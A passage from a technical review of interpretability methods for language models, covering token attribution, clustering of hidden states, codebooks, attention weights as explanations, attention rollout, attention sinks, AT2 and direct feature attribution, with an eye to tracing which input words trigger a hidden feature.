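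Trained networks might not resemble these constructions, so the worst-case theorem doesn't prove that the scores are usually wrong. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore tested networks trained on five tabular datasets and three image datasets. Integrated gradients and SHAP performed about as well as guessing in almost all cases. Plain gradients did better on some of the tabular datasets but not on the images. None of the networks were language models, so the result may not carry over to text, but people who use these methods on text now need to show that they work there.

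The theorem also doesn't rule out every method. Plain gradients are reliable for sufficiently small changes. The theorem doesn't apply to gradient times input, which isn't complete: its scores of 1 and 1 add up to 2, but the value is 1. It also doesn't apply directly to DecompX, which has no baseline, although DecompX gave the same scores for both small functions.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question precisely and then running the model enough times to answer it. For one question about ten continuous inputs, they calculate that about 20,000 runs would suffice for a very reliable answer. Checking whether a feature still fires without a particular word takes only one extra run. The number of runs grows quickly for combinations of words, which matter, as the two small functions show. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when inputs are correlated, as words in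 a text usually are, no ranking of them can have all of three desirable properties, which include faithfulness and stability.

### Recent evaluations on language models

Evaluations on current language models mostly remove the highest-scoring tokens and measure how much less likely the model's answer becomes. *Jacobian Scopes* (2026) uses this test to compare gradient times input and integrated gradients with two scores that don't depend on which answer we want to explain. These target-blind scores did as well or better in most settings. The main exception was a translation task with Gemma-3 4B, where integrated gradients with 20 points had the best average.

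The likely explanation is that some tokens matter for almost anything the model does with a text, so removing them damages every answer. A method can then pass a removal test by choosing these tokens, without explaining the particular answer. This would be a bigger problem for hidden features, because a method could choose the same tokens for every feature active at a position and still do well on the test.

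The way a test uses the scores can also distort the result. Some tests keep each token with a probability equal to its score. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) points out that a method with higher average scores then keeps more of the text, and may do better for that reason alone. It proposes comparing methods at the same average probability of keeping a token.

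Hate-speech detection is closer to the reviewer's task. According to *DMDIntel* (2026), removing the words that integrated gradients ranks highest lowers accuracy a lot on a hate-speech dataset, but the method concentrates on a few openly abusive words and overlooks context. The paper counts this narrow focus as a weakness of the method, but the classifier itself may rely on those few words, which would be consistent with the large drop in accuracy.

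These removal tests all evaluate explanations of the model's output. A comparable test for hidden features would be to take two features active at the same position, score the input tokens for each, and remove the top-scoring tokens for one feature at a time. If the scores are specific, removing a feature's top tokens should lower its activation more than the other feature's.

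## Clusters of hidden states as an indirect route to words

Suppose a token score identifies "good" in "The film was not good." as a source of the verdict feature. The score doesn't show what the model represents at that word, which could be praise, negated praise or just an adjective. One way to find out is to search a large body of text for words with similar hidden states. If they are words like "great" and "superb", the state probably represents praise. If they are "dull", "weak" and the "funny" in "not funny", the model has probably taken the "not" into account.

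This approach avoids inversion because the researcher only compares states that the model has computed from real texts. But the neighbours come from other texts, so they can't be source tokens in the text being studied. They only help the researcher work out what the state has in common with them.

### Sorting BERT's hidden states into groups

In *Discovering Latent Concepts Learned in BERT*, Dalvi, Khan and colleagues (2022) started with 250,000 news sentences, about 5 million tokens. They removed function words, words that occurred only once and words that occurred more than ten times, which left about 210,000 tokens. They then ran the sentences through BERT and recorded the hidden state of each remaining word at every layer. If the tokenizer had split a word, they averaged the states of its pieces.

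The next step was hierarchical clustering. At first, each state is a cluster of its own. The algorithm then repeatedly merges the two clusters whose merger least increases the total spread within clusters. For clusters with $n_a$ and $n_b$ members and means $\mu_a$ and $\mu_b$, the increase is

$$\frac{n_a n_b}{n_a + n_b}\,\lVert \mu_a - \mu_b \rVert^2$$

Suppose each state is a single number, with "terrible" at 0, "awful" at 1, "dull" at 4 and "superb" at 10. The algorithm first merges "terrible" and "awful", which raises the sum of squared distances from states to their cluster means by 0.5. It then adds "dull" to this pair, because that raises the sum by about 8.2, while merging "dull" with "superb" would raise it by 18. The last merger would raise it by about 52. A researcher who wants two clusters stops before the last merger and gets one cluster of three negative words and another containing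 only "superb".

Dalvi and colleagues stopped at 1,000 clusters per layer. Three annotators read the words in 279 clusters from the last layer, and the sentences they came from, and judged whether each cluster was meaningful. They found a common property in 243 clusters (87%) and used 174 different labels, 152 of them about meaning. This standard was fairly easy to meet, because any shared property of spelling, grammar, meaning or position counted. It would help to know how often annotators find such a property in random groups of words.

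Some of the distinctions are quite fine, such as BERT's separate clusters for decimal numbers in percentages and in sums of money. The word "housekeeping", from a headline about welfare staff who uncovered a benefits error, was in a cluster with "Granny", "Maid" and "Nanny". Nothing in the headline refers to women, so the cluster reveals an association BERT learned in training.

The choice of words limits what such clusters can explain. "Good", "not" and the full stop are far too common to have passed the filter, so none of the 1,000 clusters would contain any token from the verdict in our example.

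### LACOAT in four steps

In *Latent Concept-based Explanation of NLP Models*, Yu, Dalvi and colleagues (2024) use these clusters to explain a classifier's prediction for one text. Their method, Latent Concept Attribution (LACOAT), first clusters hidden states from the classifier's training texts. They made 400 clusters for sentiment in film reviews and 600 for part-of-speech tagging, which labels each word as a noun, verb and so on. They kept up to 20 occurrences of each word, so common words were included this time. They also kept the classification token, a marker that BERT places at the start of every text. The classifier predicts sentiment from this token's last hidden state.

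For a new text, LACOAT uses integrated gradients to score the hidden states at the chosen layer. It keeps the highest-scoring ones until their scores add up to at least half of the total score. If "not" has 35% of the total, "good" 30% and "film" 15%, the method keeps "not" and "good".

A second, much simpler classifier then assigns each of these states to a cluster. It computes the probability that state $h$ belongs to cluster $k$ as

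$$p(k \mid h) = \frac{\exp(v_k \cdot h + b_k)}{\sum_m \exp(v_m \cdot h + b_m)}$$

where training fits the vector $v_k$ and the number $b_k$ for each cluster. It would be simpler to choose the cluster with the nearest mean, but Dalvi and colleagues had found this inaccurate because the clusters have irregular shapes.

Finally, ChatGPT receives the text and the members of the cluster and describes what they have in common. Yu and colleagues left out the classifier's prediction. When they had included it, ChatGPT produced an explanation that fitted the prediction even when the prediction was wrong.

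### Mapping accuracy and human judgements

To test the mapping step, the researchers held back 10% of the clustered states and checked whether the simple classifier assigned them to their original clusters.

| Position of the right cluster (BERT, layer 12) | Part-of-speech tagging | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|
| First | 84.19% | 68.24% |
| Among the first two | 94.15% | 83.24% |
| Among the first five | 99.05% | 94.24% |

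For sentiment, the method therefore chooses the wrong cluster for nearly a third of the states, though it is right every time in the lowest layers. Yu and colleagues attribute the decline to the states lying closer together in the last layer, and the high top-five figures support this.

At layer 12, 230 of the 400 sentiment clusters consisted almost entirely of tokens from negative reviews, so the classifier can pick the wrong cluster and still get the sentiment right. However, its accuracy only measures agreement with the original clustering and doesn't show that the cluster describes anything the model used.

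Four annotators also judged LACOAT's explanations of 50 predictions. (An appendix gives the number as 100, but the reported answers add up to 50.) The cluster helped them understand the prediction in 44 cases and made no difference in the other six. ChatGPT's description of the cluster helped in only 17 cases and hindered in four, and the annotators considered it accurate in only 22. Showing a reviewer the members of the cluster therefore seems better than showing a summary of them.

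In a separate comparison, annotators rated LACOAT at least as useful as both integrated gradients alone and a third method, Cockatiel, for 89% of the texts. LACOAT had an advantage because the annotators saw its explanations for three layers and the other methods' for only one. A more basic limitation is that people can judge whether an explanation is convincing but not whether it is true of the model.

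### Two steps that can each mislead

LACOAT chooses a word using attribution alone, then interprets it using only the cluster. Suppose integrated gradients wrongly picks out "film" in our sentence. The cluster might contain "movie", "sequel" and "documentary", and the description "kinds of film" would be accurate and coherent but irrelevant to the model's prediction. A coherent cluster is therefore not evidence that LACOAT found the right word.

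The opposite error is to choose the right word but assign it to the wrong cluster. If the mapping step puts "good" with "great" and "superb", a reviewer will conclude that the model did not encode the negation, even if its hidden state does.

The description of a cluster can add a third error. In one of Yu and colleagues' examples, a model wrongly tagged the adjective "deputy" as a noun. The cluster contained both nouns and adjectives, which is a clue to the mistake, but ChatGPT described all the words as nouns.

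It is also hard to get both the location and the meaning from the same layer. In one sentiment-task example, the cluster for the highest-scoring word at layer 0 contained comparatives and superlatives, both positive and negative. At layer 6, it was mostly negative adjectives and adverbs. At layer 12, the highest-scoring token was the classification token, so the cluster consisted of other reviews and didn't identify any word.

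Yu and colleagues consider the last layer's explanations the most informative, which is reasonable for someone who wants to understand the verdict. But a reviewer tracing an alarm would get a handful of similar prompts and still not know which words to look at.

### How many clusters, and what they have in common

There is no correct number of clusters. In the example with four adjectives, stopping at three clusters instead of two would separate "dull" from "terrible" and "awful", and either division is defensible. Dalvi and colleagues tried two standard statistical criteria for choosing the number, but neither was reliable. They settled on 1,000 to avoid many clusters that were very large or contained fewer than five different words. With hierarchical clustering, a researcher can go up a level when a cluster looks too narrow. The annotators judged that 142 of 187 clusters would still be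 meaningful if merged with the nearest cluster in the hierarchy.

Many clusters group words by form rather than meaning. In BERT's embedding layer, the most common shared property was a sequence of letters. Such clusters became rarer in higher layers, but 229 of the 1,000 clusters at layer 12 consisted almost entirely of words with the same capitalisation. The names in a cluster of German places share both a country and a capital letter. If a feature fires on them, the cluster alone can't show whether the feature responds to the country or the capital letter.

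*From Directions to Regions* (Shafran, Ronen and colleagues, 2026) studied the effect of the number of clusters in newer models. The researchers divided 100 million hidden states per layer from Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B into 1,000, 8,000 or 32,000 regions. With more regions, a larger share were narrow, such as one for the word "National" in different contexts. Narrow regions are of little use to a reviewer, who can already see the word. As the number of regions grew, Gemma's came to follow mainly the type of token, while most of Llama's still covered broad themes at 32,000.

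Their method also lets a state belong partly to several regions. Each region $k$ has a bell-shaped density $p(h \mid k)$ and a weight $\pi_k$ for how common it is, and the state's degree of membership is

$$R_k(h) = \frac{\pi_k\, p(h \mid k)}{\sum_m \pi_m\, p(h \mid m)}$$

The state at "good" might get 0.7 for a region of negative judgements and 0.3 for a region of praise, whereas ordinary clustering would assign it only to the first. However, these numbers are probabilities that add up to 1, based on a model in which each state comes from a single region. A full stop that marks both a negative verdict and the end of a sentence belongs fully to both groups. An SAE can represent this with two active units, but the two probabilities can't both be 1.

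The method partly makes up for this by giving each region ten directions in which its members vary. Shafran and colleagues found that concepts such as emotions often extend over several neighbouring regions, so a single region can still be too narrow a description. *Through the LENS* (2026) applies the same technique to models that process images as well as text.

### Codebooks in place of clustering

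Hierarchical clustering compares every state with every other, so its memory use grows with the square of the number of states. Dalvi and colleagues needed about 400 gigabytes for 200,000 states. Learning a codebook, a fixed list of vectors, and assigning each state to the nearest one uses less memory.

Garg, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-Layer Discrete Concept Discovery for Interpreting Language Models*, train a codebook of 400 vectors to connect two layers. In BERT, for example, their method slightly adjusts each hidden state from layer 8, replaces it with a nearby code, and uses a small transformer to predict the states at layer 12. If $z$ is the adjusted state, $e$ its code, $y$ the true state at the higher layer and $\hat{y}$ the prediction, training minimises

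$$\lVert y - \hat{y} \rVert^2 + 0.1\,\lVert z - e \rVert^2$$

The first term makes the codes useful for predicting the higher layer, and the second keeps the adjusted states close to their codes. All tokens with the same code form a group, much like a cluster. The transformer also has access to the adjusted states, so the codes don't have to carry all the information needed for the prediction.

To compare this method with LACOAT's clustering, the researchers used integrated gradients to find the highest-scoring token in each text and looked up that token's code or cluster. They then removed the corresponding direction from a vector representing the whole text and measured how accurately a separately trained probe could still classify the text. Integrated gradients again located the token, so the comparison tests only the codes and clusters.

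The codebook caused the largest drop in accuracy in 5 of 12 combinations of model and dataset, and clustering did in 3. Variants with one layer or with SAEs caused the largest drop in the other 4. The codebook did better than clustering in 8 of the 12 combinations, though one of those was practically a tie. Clustering did better on all three datasets with Llama-2-7b.

On film reviews with RoBERTa, accuracy fell from 88% to 6% with the codebook and to 63% with clustering. Guessing would give about 50%, so lost information alone can't explain the drop to 6%. The codebook change must have pushed nearly every review to the wrong side of the probe's boundary.

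It is also unclear whether the particular code matters. Yu and colleagues had tested LACOAT similarly by subtracting a cluster's mean from the classification token's last state. This changed 44% of RoBERTa's sentiment predictions, compared with 0.14% for a random vector of the same length. But a cluster's mean resembles the states in it, so subtracting it is bound to remove a large part of the state, while subtracting a random vector doesn't.

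Garg and colleagues used a better control by also removing codes that belonged to other tokens. The chosen code caused the larger drop in eight of nine combinations. With RoBERTa on news articles, however, the other codes accounted for about 70% of the drop, so a large part of the effect there wasn't specific to the chosen token.

People found the codebook's groups easier to interpret than those from clustering. In a small study, 14 annotators guessed the model's verdict on 19 film reviews after seeing only word clouds of the groups. They were right 78% of the time with the codebook and 54% with clustering, which is barely better than chance.

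One of the examples also shows how such groups can mislead. In a negative review, the word "entertainment" received a code whose tokens came almost entirely from negative reviews, and in a positive review it received one whose tokens came mostly from positive reviews. The codes clearly reflect context, but "entertainment" may not have contributed to the model's prediction in either review, since its hidden state may only have picked up the sentiment from other words, as a full stop's does.

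*Vector Quantized Latent Concepts* (Yu, Garg and colleagues, 2026) describes a single-layer codebook that processed 500,000 states in about nine minutes with 2.5 gigabytes of memory. LACOAT's clustering took about 3.5 hours for 100,000 states and failed above 200,000. The codebook also had the largest effect on the model's confidence in six of nine tests, though often by a small margin. K-means, a much older and simpler clustering method, had the largest effect in the other three and was slightly faster, but it used more memory.

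Both codebook methods assign a state to the nearest vector, an approach that Dalvi and colleagues had rejected for irregular clusters. Adjusting the states first may solve that problem, but these tests don't isolate the effect of the adjustment. Hassan Sajjad co-wrote the original BERT study, the LACOAT paper and both codebook papers, so tests by an independent group would be valuable.

### Reading one feature from a cluster

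To use LACOAT for a hidden feature, we could score the tokens for $f$ instead of for the model's prediction. But the cluster depends on the whole hidden state and not on the direction $w$, so all features read from the same state would get the same cluster. Hou and Castanon's method can also have this problem.

A simple remedy would be to compute $f$ for every member of the cluster. If the verdict feature averages 2.0 in the cluster, with little variation among the members, and 0.1 in the whole corpus, then what the members have in common is a plausible account of what the feature detects. If the values vary as much within the cluster as in the corpus, the cluster reflects some other property of the state. The researcher already has the hidden states, so this check requires only one dot product per member.

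A cluster describes only the state at the full stop, even if it fits the feature well. We still need token scores or a trace through the attention heads to connect that state to "not" and "good".

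## Attention weights as pointers to tokens

Attention weights resemble such a trace, and mapping them takes almost no extra computation because the model already computes them. Suppose a head at the full stop gives a weight of 0.6 to "good" and 0.3 to "not". We can draw an arrow to each word, but the weights alone don't show that "good" supplied 60% of the verdict feature.

This map has three gaps. First, the head adds $a_{ij} W h_j$ to the hidden state at the full stop, so if the vector $W h_j$ is close to zero, even a weight $a_{ij}$ of 0.6 adds almost nothing. Second, the arrow leads to a position rather than a word, and the hidden state there already contains information from other words, as the BERT experiments showed. Third, one head is a small part of a model. Mistral-7B has 1,024 heads, and a head in a later layer reads hidden states that many earlier heads have already changed.

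### Different weights with the same output

Brunner and colleagues asked whether a head's output determines its weights. Let $t_j = W h_j$ be the vector that the head reads from position $j$, so that its output is $\sum_j a_j t_j$. If we change each weight by an amount $c_j$, the output stays the same as long as

$$\sum_j c_j t_j = 0$$

The matrix $W$ compresses each hidden state into a vector whose length is the head dimension, 64 in BERT, and then expands it again. The condition therefore amounts to at most 64 independent equations, while a text of 128 tokens has 128 unknown changes $c_j$. That leaves at least $128 - 64 = 64$ independent directions in which the weights can change without affecting the output. The weights must also add up to 1, so the changes must add up to 0. This adds one more equation and leaves at least 63 independent directions.

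Weights also can't be negative, but this rarely removes the freedom. Softmax makes every weight greater than zero, so a small enough step in any free direction keeps them all positive. These steps must be very small if one position has nearly all the weight.

Different attention weights can produce the same output. Suppose a head with dimension 1 reads the numbers 1, 2 and 3 from three tokens. Weights of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2 give an output of 2. Weights of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4 also give 2, although the middle token now has the smallest weight instead of the largest.

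The model still computes a single set of weights for each text, and anyone with access to the model can record it. But the output doesn't determine which weights produced it. If a verdict feature has the value 2, it doesn't follow that the head gave "good" a weight of 0.6. *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification*, a 2021 reply, argues that the weights are more constrained than this count suggests, because the model computes them from key vectors that the count ignores. It still finds that the weights aren't always unique.

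Brunner and colleagues propose a corrected version called effective attention. They split the weights into a part along the free directions, which has no effect on the output, and a part at right angles to them, and keep only the second part. In the example, both sets of weights have the same effective attention, about 0.14, 0.29 and 0.43. These numbers also give the output 2, but they don't add up to 1, and in other cases some are negative.

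The example also shows a drawback of effective attention, which ranks the third token first in both cases, although the head gave most of its weight to the second token in one case and equal weights to the first and third in the other. Effective attention depends only on the head's output and the vectors available to the head, so it can't show which tokens the head attended to.

On Wikipedia passages of up to 128 tokens, BERT's effective attention was identical to its raw attention when the passage was shorter than 64 tokens, and the correlation between the two fell as passages grew longer. In the middle layers, BERT gives a lot of raw attention to the separator token, a marker at the end of each text. That peak disappeared in the effective attention, so it had no influence on the heads' output, and treating it as a pointer to the separator would have been misleading.

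### "Attention is not Explanation" and the reply

A well-known dispute from 2019 was also about whether other weights could have given the same result. *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) studied networks with a single attention layer on top of an LSTM, an older type of network that reads a text word by word. The LSTMs read in both directions, so each hidden state the attention layer received could already contain information from the whole text.

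If attention weights explain a prediction, they should roughly agree with other measures of a word's importance. Jain and Wallace found only weak agreement in models that used an LSTM. The average rank correlation between weights and gradients ranged from 0.08 to 0.47 depending on the dataset and class (1 would mean identical rankings), and correlations with the effect of deleting each word were similar. When they replaced the LSTM with a layer that processes each word separately, the correlation with gradients rose to between 0.48 and 0.84.

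The weights correlate much more closely with the importance of words when each position holds only its own word, which is good evidence that mixing is a large part of the problem. *Is Sparse Attention more Interpretable?* (2021) adds support, as it found that attention weights correlated more strongly with the importance of the hidden states than with that of the input words.

Jain and Wallace then changed the weights while keeping the rest of the network fixed. Shuffling the weights at random often made little difference to the prediction. They also searched, separately for each text, for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals but changed the prediction by no more than 0.01. In one negative film review, the original weights highlighted "waste" and the alternative weights highlighted "was", but the prediction was practically the same. A picture of the original weights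 would suggest that "waste" was responsible for the prediction, and Jain and Wallace consider such pictures misleading.

One exception was a model that recognised diabetes from hospital records. Its predictions depended on a few telltale words, and moving attention away from those words changed the prediction. Jain and Wallace also acknowledge that gradients are not a ground truth, and that the network might be very unlikely to produce the alternative weights.

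Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the correlations convincing but not the altered weights. A network learns to compute its attention weights together with its other parameters, so weights set by hand for one text don't belong to any trained model. Such weights are also easy to find, because an average film review in these data has 179 tokens, so 179 weights combine into a single prediction. This is the counting argument from the previous section, with one equation instead of 64.

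They first fixed all the attention weights at the same value and retrained the models. On two news datasets, the F1 score, a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1, hardly changed, falling from 0.964 to 0.960 on one and from 0.942 to 0.934 on the other. If a model doesn't need attention for a task, showing that changes to the attention weights have no effect proves little. On the diabetes records, where attention was useful, the score fell from 0.775 to 0.706.

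To give the alternative weights a fairer test, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained whole models to imitate the original predictions with different attention. Training minimised

$$\text{difference in predictions} - \lambda \times \text{difference in attention}$$

where $\lambda$ sets how much the difference in attention counts. This worked. On film reviews, one such model had a score of 0.906, about the same as the original, although its attention differed by 0.405 on a scale that ends at about 0.69. But for the same difference in attention, these models had to change their predictions more than the search on single texts had suggested.

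They then tested whether the weights were useful outside the model that produced them. They gave various sets of weights to a simple network that sees each word without its context, and trained it on the same tasks.

| Weights given to the simple network | Diabetes records | Film-review sentences | Full film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for all words | 0.404 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple network itself | 0.699 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
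| From the original LSTM | 0.753 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| From the model trained to differ | 0.503 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original weights helped most on all three datasets, so they contain information about which words matter. On a fourth dataset, about types of anaemia, the alternative weights did about equally well, scoring 0.932 against 0.931 for the original weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter suggest that the alternative weights could not differ much from the original ones because a few indicative words dominate these records.

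The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Wiegreffe and Pinter accept that alternative weights exist for some tasks, and that this calls for caution when someone wants a single true explanation of a prediction. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) could train such alternatives for classification but not for question answering or for judging whether one sentence follows from another. There may therefore be less freedom to change the weights when a model has to produce more than a yes or a no.

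The uncontested correlations matter most for tracing a feature. Given these figures, a high weight is a reason to look at a word but only weak evidence that the word was important. The experiments used networks with one attention layer, whereas a transformer has many, and each layer further mixes information across tokens.

### Weighting by the length of the vector

The gap that is easiest to repair is the missing vector. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, multiply the weight by the length of the vector it applies to:

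$$\lVert a_{ij} W h_j \rVert$$

If the attention weights from the full stop are 0.8 for a position whose vector has length 0.5 and 0.2 for one whose vector has length 4, the weighted vectors have lengths 0.4 and 0.8. The second position adds twice as much as the first, even though its weight is a quarter as large.

Kobayashi and colleagues analysed BERT on 992 pairs of Wikipedia paragraphs and found that the separator token had large attention weights but short vectors. The rank correlation between the two was –0.69, compared with –0.06 for ordinary tokens. They interpret attention to the separator as a way of collecting almost no information. Effective attention also removed the separator's peak, but it changes nothing in texts shorter than the head dimension, whereas vector length can be used for any text.

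Common words generally had shorter vectors than rare words, but the attention weights hardly depended on how common a word was. Raw weights can therefore overstate the contribution of words like "the".

Translation provides a test with known answers, because people can mark which German word corresponds to which English one. In the best layer of a translation model, the weights gave an alignment error rate of 29.8% and the corrected values 25.0%. Two standard alignment programs reached 28.4% and 21.0%. These figures come from the better of two ways of matching positions to words, but the corrected values also had a lower error rate than the weights with the other.

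Newer evidence comes from GPT-type language models. In *Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models*, Maiorca, Nelson and Locatello (2026) added up the corrected weights for each input token over all heads and all later positions. They compared this sum with the overall size of the gradients of the model's outputs with respect to that token. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small open model, the average rank correlation over 85 documents was 0.635, compared with 0.534 for uncorrected weights.

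Attention summed over a whole model seems to be a fair guide to which tokens matter in general, but it reveals little about any one feature. Maiorca and colleagues compared 67 models and found that they ranked the tokens in the same document similarly, with an average correlation of 0.87 between each model and the others combined. A ranking that so many different models share must depend mostly on the text, so it can't show why one feature fired at one position.

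A vector's length also doesn't capture its direction. Two long vectors can cancel each other, and a long vector adds nothing to a feature if it is at right angles to the feature's direction $w$.

### Rollout through several layers

Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, deal with the mixing of words by following the weights back through all the layers. Their method, attention rollout, averages the weights over the heads of each layer. It then allows for the fact that each layer adds to the existing hidden state, by assuming that half of the new state comes from attention and half from the old state at the same position:

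$$\hat{A}^l = 0.5\,A^l + 0.5\,I$$

Here $A^l$ is the table of averaged weights in layer $l$, and $I$ is the table in which each position gives all its weight to itself. Multiplying the tables of all the layers gives a score for each input token.

Suppose that in layer 1, "good" gives 0.4 of its attention to "not" and 0.6 to itself, while the full stop attends only to itself. In layer 2, the full stop gives 0.6 to "good" and 0.4 to itself. After the correction, "good" takes 0.2 from "not" and 0.8 from itself in layer 1, and the full stop takes 0.3 from "good" and 0.7 from itself in layer 2. At the full stop, "not" therefore scores 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06, "good" scores 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24, and the full stop scores the remaining 0.7. The layer 2 weights alone would give "not" a score of 0. In a larger model, many paths lead from a word to the full stop. *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information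 in the Transformer* (2022) shows with a small example how rollout adds them all up.

Abnar and Zuidema also tried a variant, attention flow, which treats the weights as the capacities of pipes. The most that can pass along a path is the smallest weight on it, not the product of the weights. In the example, 0.2 could flow from "not" to the full stop. The computation time grows with the fourth power of the text's length, so the method isn't practical for a prompt of several thousand words.

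They tested both methods on a six-layer transformer they had trained to decide whether a missing verb should be singular or plural. They replaced each word in turn with an unknown-word token and compared the effect with the attention scores. At the last layer, the rank correlation was 0.29 for raw weights, 0.71 for rollout and 0.70 for flow. At the first layer, however, it was 0.69 for raw weights and 0.32 for both rollout and flow. Rollout's gain over raw weights nearly disappeared in a larger model that classified film reviews, where the correlation with gradients was 0.09 for raw weights and 0.13 for rollout.

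The weak result on film reviews isn't surprising, because rollout ignores the vectors and so counts a large weight in full even when the vector is close to zero. It also ignores the MLPs and the differences between heads, and it assumes an equal split between old and new information. Abnar and Zuidema themselves point out a further problem in GPT-type models. Early tokens get high scores just because of where they are, since every position can attend to the first tokens but few can attend to the last ones.

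All the scores are positive and independent of $w$, so every feature at the full stop would get the same explanation. DecompX avoids this by carrying vectors through the layers, whereas rollout carries only weights.

### Attention sinks

In GPT-type models, a large share of attention goes to tokens unrelated to the content. A head's weights must add up to 1 even when no earlier position holds anything useful, so the head puts weight on these tokens, which researchers call attention sinks. The most common sink is the marker at the beginning of every text, which is the same in every prompt and has much the same role as BERT's separator token.

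Oskin (2026), in *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models*, measured how all 1,024 heads of Mistral-7B distribute their attention weight. The measurements covered 102,400 positions in 100 passages of 2,048 tokens, taken from four novels. Attention sinks received 59.8% of the weight overall. Their share was 84% at layer 2 and between 35% and 39% at layers 0 and 13. If a reviewer traced an alarm back through the largest weights, many of the paths would end at the start of the prompt.

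The exact figure depends on Oskin's broad definition, which counts the first 64 positions, all line breaks, and any token with more than 5% of the attention in its passage. Some of these tokens may well have contributed content, especially in a short prompt that puts the request in its first sentence.

Sinks serve a purpose in the model. Oskin took the weight that a head gave to sinks and spread it evenly over the 64 most recent tokens. In the two layers he mentions, this did more damage than switching the head off. The sink therefore lets a head stay inactive, and removing it forces the head to add noise. For tracing, it is safest to leave sinks out of the display but keep their weight in the calculation. Rescaling the other weights to add up to 1 would make an inactive head appear to be using information from other tokens.

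About half of the remaining attention went to the same token or to the 64 tokens before it. Content words further back received 18.4%, and function words further back 17.3%. Hardly any heads specialised in one kind of attention. Oskin sorted the attention into twelve kinds, such as attention to the previous token or to an earlier occurrence of the same word, and the median head spent only 23% of its non-sink attention on its main kind. So a label such as "the head that looks at the previous token" would be inaccurate for most heads most of the time.

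Some heads are nevertheless informative. Oskin predicted the next token by finding the earlier occurrence of the current word that a head attended to and copying what followed it. He picked the 16 heads for which this worked best on half of the novels, tested them on the other half, then swapped the halves and repeated the process. Thirteen heads, all in layers 15 to 22, were among the 16 picked both times. Averaging their attention with that of a thousand other heads would hide much of this information.

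### Learning how far to trust each head

*Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) starts from this point. Its method, AT2, gives each head a coefficient for how well the head's attention predicts the effect of removing text. AT2 builds on an earlier method that doesn't use attention.

The earlier method comes from Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*. It explains a statement that a model has generated from a document by finding the sentences that led to it. ContextCite removes a random half of the sentences, on average, and measures how probable the original statement still is. After a few dozen such trials, it fits a linear formula that predicts the result from the sentences that were present:

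$$\hat{y} = b + \sum_i s_i v_i$$

Here $v_i$ is 1 if sentence $i$ was present and 0 if not, and $\hat{y}$ estimates the log-odds of the statement, $\log \frac{p}{1-p}$. The fitted number $s_i$ is the score of sentence $i$. In one example, 32 trials were enough for a document of 98 sentences. This works because usually only a few sentences matter, and the fitting procedure favours formulas in which most scores are zero.

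A linear formula can't represent combinations of words. The section on token scores described two small functions, one where both words are necessary and one where either word is sufficient. An ordinary linear fit to random removals gives each word a score of 0.5 for both functions, as integrated gradients did.

ContextCite needs new trials for every statement. AT2 does the trials once, on a training set, and uses them to learn a coefficient $\theta_h$ for each head $h$. The score of token $i$ is then

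$$s_i = \sum_h \theta_h\, \bar{a}_{h,i}$$

where $\bar{a}_{h,i}$ is the weight that head $h$ gives to the token, averaged over the words of the generated statement. Suppose one head gives 0.5 to "not" and 0.1 to "film", and another gives 0.05 to "not" and 0.8 to "film". A plain average ranks "film" first. If training has shown the first head to be reliable and the second to be useless, with coefficients of 2 and 0, "not" scores 1 and "film" scores 0.2.

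The training set had 2,000 examples with 32 trials each, so training took about as much compute as running the model 64,000 times. After that, scoring a new statement took less than half the time of a single run of Llama-3.1-8B, even when AT2 had to recompute the attention weights. ContextCite needed at least 32 runs per statement for similar accuracy. Including training, AT2 uses less compute than ContextCite after a little over 2,000 statements, which a monitoring system could easily process in a day.

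Cohen-Wang and colleagues measured accuracy by removing the five highest-scoring tokens or sentences to see how much less probable the statement became, and by checking how well the scores predicted the effects of random removals. On tasks such as summarising news and answering questions from documents, AT2 was about as accurate as ContextCite's approach with many trials. It consistently beat the plain average over heads, which did especially badly with Phi-3.5-mini, a small model from Microsoft. It also beat gradients, but this comparison, like the one with DecompX, left out the gradient's sign.

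Coefficients trained on general instructions worked about as well as those trained on the task itself, and coefficients learned for single tokens also worked for sentences. Keeping only the passages with the highest AT2 scores and letting the model answer again improved its answers to questions that require two passages more than using ContextCite with 32 trials did.

The tests favor AT2 because they measure the effects of removing text, which AT2 was trained to predict. This is reasonable if the user cares about those effects. Removing half of a document also produces text unlike the model's usual input, and the coefficients may partly reflect how the model responds to such text. *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (2026) applies the same idea to images, using the attention weights of every head to predict the effect of blocking a region of the image.

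AT2 and ContextCite explain the probability of text the model has generated, not the value of a hidden feature. In principle, we could replace that probability with the value of the verdict feature at the full stop. We would use only the heads in the layers below the feature and learn new coefficients, because the heads that matter for a reply may be irrelevant to the feature. Each run gives the values of all the features, so many features could share the same 64,000 runs, and only the fitting would have to be repeated for each one.

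A head's coefficient would still be the same for every token, so if the head attends equally to "terrible" in one review and "superb" in another, AT2 would give both words the same score from that head. But "terrible" should raise the verdict feature and "superb" should lower it. The attention weights don't contain this difference, which is in the vectors the head copies.

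## Splitting a feature's value among source tokens through attention heads

Direct feature attribution (DFA) multiplies each of these vectors by its attention weight and takes the dot product with the feature's direction, which gives every source token a signed share of the feature's value. Even if a head attends equally to "terrible" and "superb", the two words can get scores of opposite sign. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kissane, Krzyzanowski et al., 2024) describes the method for features that an SAE finds in the output of an attention layer.

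### One term per head and source position

Before an attention layer combines its heads, each head $h$ has its own output at position $i$. This output is a weighted sum of value vectors $v_j^h$, which the head computes from the hidden states at the source positions:

$$z_i^h = \sum_j a_{ij}^h\, v_j^h$$

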